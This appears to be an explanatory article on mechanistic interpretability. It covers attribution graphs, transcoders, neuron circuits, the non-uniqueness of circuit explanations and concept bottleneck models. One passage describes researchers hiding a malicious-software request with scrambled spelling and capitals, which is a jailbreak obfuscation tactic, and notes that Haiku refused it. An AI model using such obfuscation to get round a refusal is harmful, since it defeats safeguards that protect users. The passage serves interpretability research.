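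Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the researchers labeled one feature as responding to sums that end in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can check a feature that seems to concern, say, harmful requests on every possible input.

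### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then fed into features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

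To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital directly, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

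The most convincing test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. Its graph had the same shape, with California features where the Texas ones had been. The researchers returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. As with the inserted carry in the sum 17 + 25, the expected result was one particular wrong answer, and the model gave it. Simply damaging the network would be unlikely to produce that answer. Swaps to places that were not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

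At least two routes led to "Austin", the shortcut and the one through the state, which makes it harder to say which part of the model produced the answer. The swap shows that the route through the state can override the shortcut when researchers boost that route, but not how much each contributed to the original answer. The graph assigns a share to each route, but only within the replacement model.

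Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers usually intervened more strongly, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

Some of the confirmations were also nearly guaranteed, because with attention frozen, fixed weights determine one feature's direct effect on another. Only the indirect effects further along the chain and the changes in the final output are real tests, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the output.

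Tracing can also reveal steps that don't show in the text. The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the line's last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

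Other groups have since rebuilt the method for models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report in a joint review that the much weaker Gemma 2 2B also activates Texas features between Dallas and Austin and has shortcuts too. By the time of the review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the technique to image generators.

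### How much of the computation the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

A harder test is to run the replacement model without the error nodes and see whether it picks the same next word as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model, and the replacement model with the best transcoder picked the same word on 50% of prompts. They included only words that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy words. But the transcoder for Haiku rebuilt the MLP outputs less accurately than the one for the research model.

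Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, report similar errors for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Features in the transcoder | Active per token | Error in the rebuilt MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The figures are averages over layers and are only roughly comparable across models. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer of Qwen the same number of active features, the error was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Their improved transcoder can use more features in the difficult layers, which reduced the error there by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. They also trained a version that activates a feature only above a learned threshold, as Anthropic's transcoders do, but with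 a different penalty for using many features. This version did worse on the same model. Its error was 32.2%, and 41% of its features were never active in a long stretch of text.

Errors accumulate along a path. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input to every feature, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the influence on a three-step path would come from the words of the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output, across a whole graph, that researchers can trace back to the prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence started in error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer, the score on the same prompt was 0.37.

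Answers to unusual prompts are harder to trace. The researchers asked Haiku for malicious software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. Safety researchers would particularly like to explain how models respond to prompts of this kind.

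The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though their inactivity can be important. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the declining features stayed off, but an ordinary graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", which only works if someone already suspects what to compare.

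Features may also be narrower than the steps people want to name. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders leave smaller errors but tend to have even narrower features.

### Steps that may exist only in the replacement

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without using the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call a match between the two mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness", which they can only check afterwards, not guarantee.

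For 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in the graph individually and measured the effect on later features. The influences shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. This makes a graph a useful source of hypotheses, but any single connection may be wrong.

They also made matching changes to the original model and to the replacement model with its error nodes, then compared the effects at each layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Agreement got much worse over many layers, and the effects diverged even more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders didn't improve faithfulness, and the largest were slightly less faithful. Long chains across many layers are therefore the least reliable part of a graph.

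Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" calls for "Denmark". With one transcoder per layer, the graph for this prompt showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But if the original model contains that mutual strengthening, the simpler graph omits part of the model's computation.

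The joint review describes a related problem with arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that language models store numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders are trained to preserve information in a few active features, but not to preserve its geometry, so they can break one smooth structure into many pieces. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it may show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

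### Why the model looked where it did

On some prompts, freezing attention leaves out more than any of these errors do. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph traced the answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is an obvious link, but did not show why attention picked out that word and not another. The researchers found that this gap made the graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

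Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap a few months later. A head scores each position for relevance by comparing it with the current one, and that score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position the head might attend to, and wᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. The largest products show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention to that position.

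In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads favoured names in general and, more specifically, names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers turned down the feature for aunt and uncle names on "Sally", only when calculating those heads' scores, Haiku began to suggest generic names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they stopped the other heads from adjusting, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, so self-repair seems to affect attention too.

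The method also uncovered an unexpected mechanism when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another set responded when they clashed. Haiku did not seem to determine the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. The researchers changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads.

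In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Haiku chose option B, 1945, because attention heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on that option. Moving the feature changed the model's answer. The graph explained how the model got from recognising the correct answer to giving its letter. It only partly explained how the model recognised the answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words that had activated the feature.

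Kamath and colleagues have to use a different kind of graph to achieve this. They use sparse autoencoders between layers instead of transcoders, so influences that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may be specific to the prompt. Their split also applies to the raw scores, before these are converted into shares of attention. A position may get a large share because the other positions scored low, and people still have to look for such cases by hand.

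Researchers cannot yet fully explain attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still holds the attention patterns fixed. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting the space in which attention heads compare tokens into a few readable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model, retraining GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. In its case study, five heads then accounted for 80% of an influence that had previously involved more than forty heads.

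### Going back to neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder copies the network imperfectly. A graph made from the network's own neurons would not need them. Researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. These circuits were about as small and as faithful as those made from sparse autoencoder features.

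They credit two changes. The first was to use the activations of an MLP's individual neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes those activations together. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to score each neuron with RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP uses the same formula as attribution patching but takes the slope from a linearised version of the model.

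RelP runs the model normally and changes only the backward calculation of slopes. Like Anthropic's method, it treats attention shares and rescaling divisors as constants. When a neuron multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, RelP treats the factor as a constant too. When the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves their slopes to avoid double counting. For example, if the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each quantity by its full slope would credit each with 6, for a total of 12. With halved slopes, each gets 3, for a total of 6. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the same experiments.

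Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per pattern and tested the circuits on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, meaning that the model kept its preference when the researchers ablated everything else and lost it when they ablated the circuit. They ran these tests in the original model, so the results don't depend on the linearised model being accurate.

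Connections were harder to narrow down to a small set than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment. Their program picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, naming a capital and saying "Austin". Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected. When the researchers suppressed Texas, for example, Llama named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

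Researchers have now found the Texas step in three models from three companies, using both transcoders and neurons. This is better evidence than any single graph, since an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder would not appear among Llama's neurons.

Using neurons solves the problem of error nodes and doesn't require training a transcoder. But the method still freezes attention, so it can't explain the "Sally" case either. A person still has to choose 23 neurons out of 257, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for people to interpret easily. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

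*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests why the two methods agree. The researchers examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features were near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with a larger share in larger models. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. They may be useful descriptions, but it is doubtful that they are steps in the model's own computation.

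Neurons still show superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mix several concepts. Neurons are also poor at representing very specific things. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders had better replacement scores than neurons, but another did not. Near copies of neurons are scarce in the early layers, where transcoders may still have the advantage.

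## Whether a prediction has one right explanation, and a short one

Asking which part of a model produced an answer assumes that there is only one correct explanation. Researchers found the same Texas step between Dallas and Austin using transcoders and using neurons. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a different explanation that would pass the same tests. Identifiability, a term from statistics, means that only one explanation satisfies the stated criteria.

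### Two readings of one small network

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two neurons can compute it:

first neuron = x₁ + x₂

second neuron = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = 3 × first neuron − 2 × second neuron

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
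| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR), checks whether both are (AND), and outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. To find this algorithm in the network, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "true". She could say that the first neuron computes OR, with 1 and 2 as true, and the second computes AND, with only 3 as true. She could also say that the first neuron computes AND, with only 2 as true, and the second computes OR, with 1 and 3 as true. Both readings give the right output for every input, but they differ on which neuron detects that both inputs are 1.

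An interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run into another, shows which reading is right here. The researcher runs the network on (1, 0) but gives the first neuron the activation of 2 that it has on (1, 1). Under the swapped reading, that activation means both inputs are 1, so the output should fall to 0. Instead it rises to 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, the answer is still 1, so the swapped reading is wrong. The original reading passes every test of this kind.

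### Every explanation of a tiny network

Such tests don't always narrow the candidates to one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list the possible circuits and check each one.

They first looked for where the computation happens by taking every possible circuit, removing the rest of the network, and running the circuit on its own. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each of the 85 neuron by neuron, accepting an interpretation if each neuron's true-or-false value followed from the values of the neurons that fed it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

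They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. Of the 56 ways to write XOR with AND, OR and negation within the depth they allowed, they tested only two on this network. They tried placing each intermediate step in different groups of neurons and checked each placement with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So the test that ruled out the swapped reading of the two-neuron network was far from enough to identify a single explanation here.

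Some of this variety may be harmless. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when its name-mover heads fail. In a network with such backups, two different circuits could each perform the task alone, and both explanations could be correct. The 85 circuits may partly reflect this redundancy. The hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit are harder to reconcile, because they assign different functions to the same neurons.

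Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started with algorithms. The medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing. The figures for circuits are underestimates because the researchers had to skip circuits that included more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

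In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations dropped significantly as the number of functions they had to learn at once rose from one to four, then showed no clear trend. Méloux and colleagues had expected that learning more functions would make a network use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternative explanations. A large language model has vastly more neurons than these networks but also vastly more functions to learn, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

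The researchers considered whether imperfect training was the cause, and concluded that better training might reduce the number of explanations but was unlikely to solve the problem. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. This is weak evidence about large models, though, because the researchers deliberately made those last layers only three neurons wide.

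Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Four thousand subsets of a Lion King circuit

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the neurons of large networks are much easier to read than his field had believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons.

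The essay included an experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons that it had found in an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%.

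Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts that this is a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether the change needed all 18 neurons or whether four of them, or a completely different four, would have been enough. A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one to answer these questions exactly for a group of that size.

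Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and gave them to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models could recall nearly all the separate facts but combined them correctly only about half the time. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that seemed to have strong effects. Yavuz then asked the model only the first half of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied those neurons' activations into the run on the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar".

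| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely needed to flip the answer. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone.

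The size of the gap between the two answers' logits may explain why. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the gap by 0.5. If the gap is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and it is easy to pick two separate subsets of five from the 12. If the gap is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine must share at least six. If this explanation is right, separate subsets should be more common when the model is less sure of its answer. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a gap below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results, so the pattern needs confirming on new questions.

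If the neurons' effects roughly add up, listing each neuron's contribution is better than naming one sufficient subset. The bank's linear model may also contain several sets of reasons that would each justify a refusal, but its staff can still state how much every term contributed to the gap from a given reference applicant. In Yavuz's three models, a scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although the subsets' effects were about a fifth smaller than the plain sum. A list of contributions would therefore lose some detail, but it wouldn't present an arbitrary choice of neurons as "the" mechanism.

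The study is small, with no more than 11 usable questions for any model, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last word of the prompt. Yavuz searched for alternatives only among the 12 chosen neurons, so there may be more elsewhere. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits and didn't check that each one changed the text the model wrote. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, and Yavuz makes no claim about Goodfire's 18 neurons. As related evidence about larger structures, Yavuz reports that Chen and colleagues found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, all sparse and faithful.

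### A group that passed the usual checks

Yavuz's other experiment casts doubt on the standard control, which compares the chosen neurons with random ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the gap between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the same neurons reduced the gap by 24% on ten new questions. Many researchers would have concluded that these neurons help the model remember capitals.

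Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the answers hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question, with a size of about 2.5 and a typical variation of 0.12. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that later layers depended on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and changing them can make the model mistake one thing for another. Yavuz found no sign that these neurons carried information about any particular country, so they don't meet the first condition, even though the model relies on them.

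Goodfire doesn't say in its public account how it removed the neurons, so readers can't tell whether the same objection applies. General damage might also be enough to produce the answer "Simba", which weakens it as evidence, because Yavuz's models typically gave the intermediate answer when they got a two-step question wrong. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California doesn't have this weakness.

The effect of Yavuz's two-step groups did depend on the question. The groups lowered the gap by 152% to 189% on their own question, but by only 9% to 18% on the others. A drop of more than 100% flips the answer. Yet when Yavuz filled the groups with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the gap still fell by 85% to 92%. Much of their effect may therefore come from disrupting "Scar", and less from anything specific to "Simba". Yavuz recommends that researchers report comparisons with both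 activations from other inputs and random neurons.

### Whether a short explanation exists

Explanations also have to be short enough for people to use. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that such short explanations may be impossible for advanced models. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, about a billion times as much space as a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something far simpler. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

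They also argue that a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, even though accidents and misuse often involve exceptions. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these unusual cases, which no simple rule gets right.

The circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 supports this second claim. It did not explain most of the model's errors until researchers enlarged it, so those errors could be explained, but only at greater length. Hendrycks and Hiscott give a similar example from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

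The first claim is more convincing for a whole model than for a single prediction. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, yet each number in it takes up only one line. The lender's list of 2,000 clauses is similar. In principle, only a small part of a terabyte of weights could matter for any given answer.

Whether a prediction has a short explanation is an empirical question, and the results so far are mixed. Even for a simple factual answer like "Austin", researchers had to leave out most of the neurons they had found to get a diagram that people could follow. Harder answers may be even more difficult to explain briefly. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare them to a driver's choice between two adjacent parking spaces, which may depend on too many small influences for the driver to name. A prediction like that would have no short explanation, even if we tried to explain only that one prediction.

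Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect explanation with compression but draw a more hopeful conclusion. A long list of a pendulum's positions over time can be reproduced from just an equation and a starting point. They argue that a network that works on new inputs must have learned regularities of this sort from its training data, since memorised answers wouldn't help with cases it had never seen, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. They admit that some networks memorise or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Their argument also sets no limit on the length of the description, which could be a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights and still fill a gigabyte.

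### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation, because each extra component doubles the number of subsets that could be the explanation. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. For 229,376 neurons, the smallest of the MLP-neuron counts mentioned earlier, the number has about 69,000 digits.

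A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. Navigation software, for example, quickly finds the shortest of astronomically many routes across a road network without checking them all. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when they have strong reasons to think that no fast method works in every case. In 2024, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether circuit discovery is intractable. Méloux and colleagues cite them for the conclusion that nobody can feasibly enumerate all the circuits in a complex model, and add that the hardness of such problems may fundamentally limit the whole approach.

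Intractability here concerns the hardest cases, and the networks people train may be easier. But researchers use approximate searches that score components one at a time or in small groups, with no guarantee. They can show that a circuit passes certain tests, but usually not that it is the smallest or only one that does. Yavuz could give exact answers only by first narrowing each search to 12 neurons.

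### Accepting several explanations

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they choose whichever suits the problem. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it helps people predict or control the network, so a network can have more than one good explanation.

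According to Méloux and colleagues, researchers resolved one dispute by clarifying what the explanations were for. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions may activate a normally dormant pathway, in which case a successful intervention gives a false picture of how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations found with their method could still be used to predict and manipulate the model.

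Taking the pragmatic view means giving up the claim that a particular part produced the answer. That is acceptable for someone who only needs to forecast outputs. In the two-neuron XOR network, both readings forecast the outputs perfectly. But an engineer who plans to change the first neuron needs the right reading, because the two predict different results from that change. The pragmatic view therefore works best when people say in advance what they want to predict or change, and then test that.

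Many explanations in science differ without conflict because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, as a broader pluralism holds. This doesn't account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible only if they addressed the same behaviour and simplified it in the same way.

### Asking more of each explanation

Others would keep the goal of a single explanation and make the tests for one stricter. The obvious extra rule is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this rule didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that it should. It would be odd to reject a completely different account of a network because it involved one more neuron.

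Méloux and colleagues see more promise in the full theory of causal abstraction, of which interchange interventions are only a part. The full theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network, and they would require researchers to show that a component has no causal role before leaving it out. They also recommend testing an explanation against several different criteria at once, as neuroscientists do. With both proposals, they concede that the criteria now in use are too weak to pick out one explanation. Both also make explanations longer, because an account that has to cover every part of a network can't leave out whatever is hard to summarise, so people who want a single explanation may have to accept a longer one.

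Cammarata expects the rest of the network to provide the missing constraints. The blogger thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that Cammarata compares interpretation to a crossword, in which each solved word limits the possible answers for its neighbours. Cammarata therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. The XOR networks that learned several functions offer some support, since learning more functions reduced the number of explanations. But it never reduced the number to one, and larger networks had more explanations.

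Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's standard for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that detects pointed objects but could have a quite different and dangerous role when it is active together with a neuron for socks. If so, some predictions would remain unexplained even if every neuron had a correct label.

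### A fact to discover, at a chosen level of detail

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains a definite explanation of its own outputs, namely the steps by which it computes them from the concepts it has learned. Researchers are trying to extract that explanation. On this view, when two explanations tie, as in the XOR results, the cause may be weak tests rather than there being no right explanation.

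But they concede that the best explanation depends on which concepts its audience already has and what the audience wants to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote another researcher, Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and they add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. So how much to include in a description of the network's steps is a choice, even if the steps themselves are a matter of fact.

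They also recognise that a network might rely on what they call alien concepts, which people could not understand even in translation. Their principle of explanatory optimism requires that few or none of these concepts are vital to a model's behaviour. They offer no argument for the principle and invite others to prove or refute it.

If people can't follow a model's detailed steps, they may still understand it at a higher level. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking molecules, and in AI Frontiers Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that AI researchers work the same way, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can already use these patterns to make a model more honest or harder to manipulate. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are missing, which suggests that the overall organisation matters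 more than any one component.

This approach leaves some questions unanswered. A developer might find a pattern that accompanies dishonest answers and suppress it without knowing which components produced any particular lie. In the lender's network, a pattern that tracks low income would help the staff monitor decisions, but they still wouldn't know whether a few neurons or thousands had compared income with $30,000.

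## Networks trained so that their logic is easier to trace

Some researchers constrain a network's training so that it ends up with parts that people can name or with few enough connections to follow. Those who explain a finished network have to work with whatever structure training gave it.

### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people have named, then works out its answer from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g is a large network that turns the input x into concept scores, and f turns those scores into an answer. One of their models grades arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 species of bird using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The researchers built both by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have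 one neuron per concept and training each of those neurons to match labels for its concept.

For birds, f is a weighted sum, so a species' score splits among the concepts as exactly as the bank's log-odds split among its variables. For x-rays, f is a small three-layer network, which is harder to read. But if the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can still correct that one score and see how the grade changes, which she couldn't do with an ordinary network because it has no number labelled "bone spur".

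Koh and colleagues trained these models in three ways. They could train f on the true concept labels, train it on g's predicted scores, or train both parts together to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where a small λ lets the network bend the concepts to get more answers right. On birds, joint training with a λ of 0.01 gave an error rate of 19.9%, compared with about 24% for the other two ways and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On x-rays, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

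### What the names leave out

In a jointly trained model, a concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.90 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. Both scores mean yes. But if f adds 100 × (score − 0.92) to the total for "raven", ravens gain 2 points and crows lose 2. The explanation would then say that black wings helped distinguish ravens from crows, even though both birds have them.

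*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that rounds every score to yes or no before f uses it. Rounding would remove the difference in this example. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the answer, which occurs in this example, from leakage in which one concept's score carries extra information about another concept.

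With enough concepts, the names may not matter. Suppose a network's last layer has two activations, a and b, and two meaningless concepts, "spicy" and "loud", happen to score a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half the difference is b, so f can recover all the information in that layer. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves more generally that if weighted sums of the activations can separate the classes, random concepts will very probably preserve that ability once their number is proportional to the number of activations.

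A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage gets that score because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### MIT's method: concepts from the network itself

People may also choose concepts that don't help with the task or that a photograph can't show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. Their method, developed at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, has five steps:

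1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard features that are almost never active.
2. For each remaining feature, show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. Freeze the original network and train a new layer to predict these marks from its activations.
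5. Train a weighted sum, with most weights at zero, to predict the class from the new layer's scores.

The researchers included steps 3 and 4, rather than using the autoencoder's features directly, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to. Training on labelled images ties the score more closely to the name.

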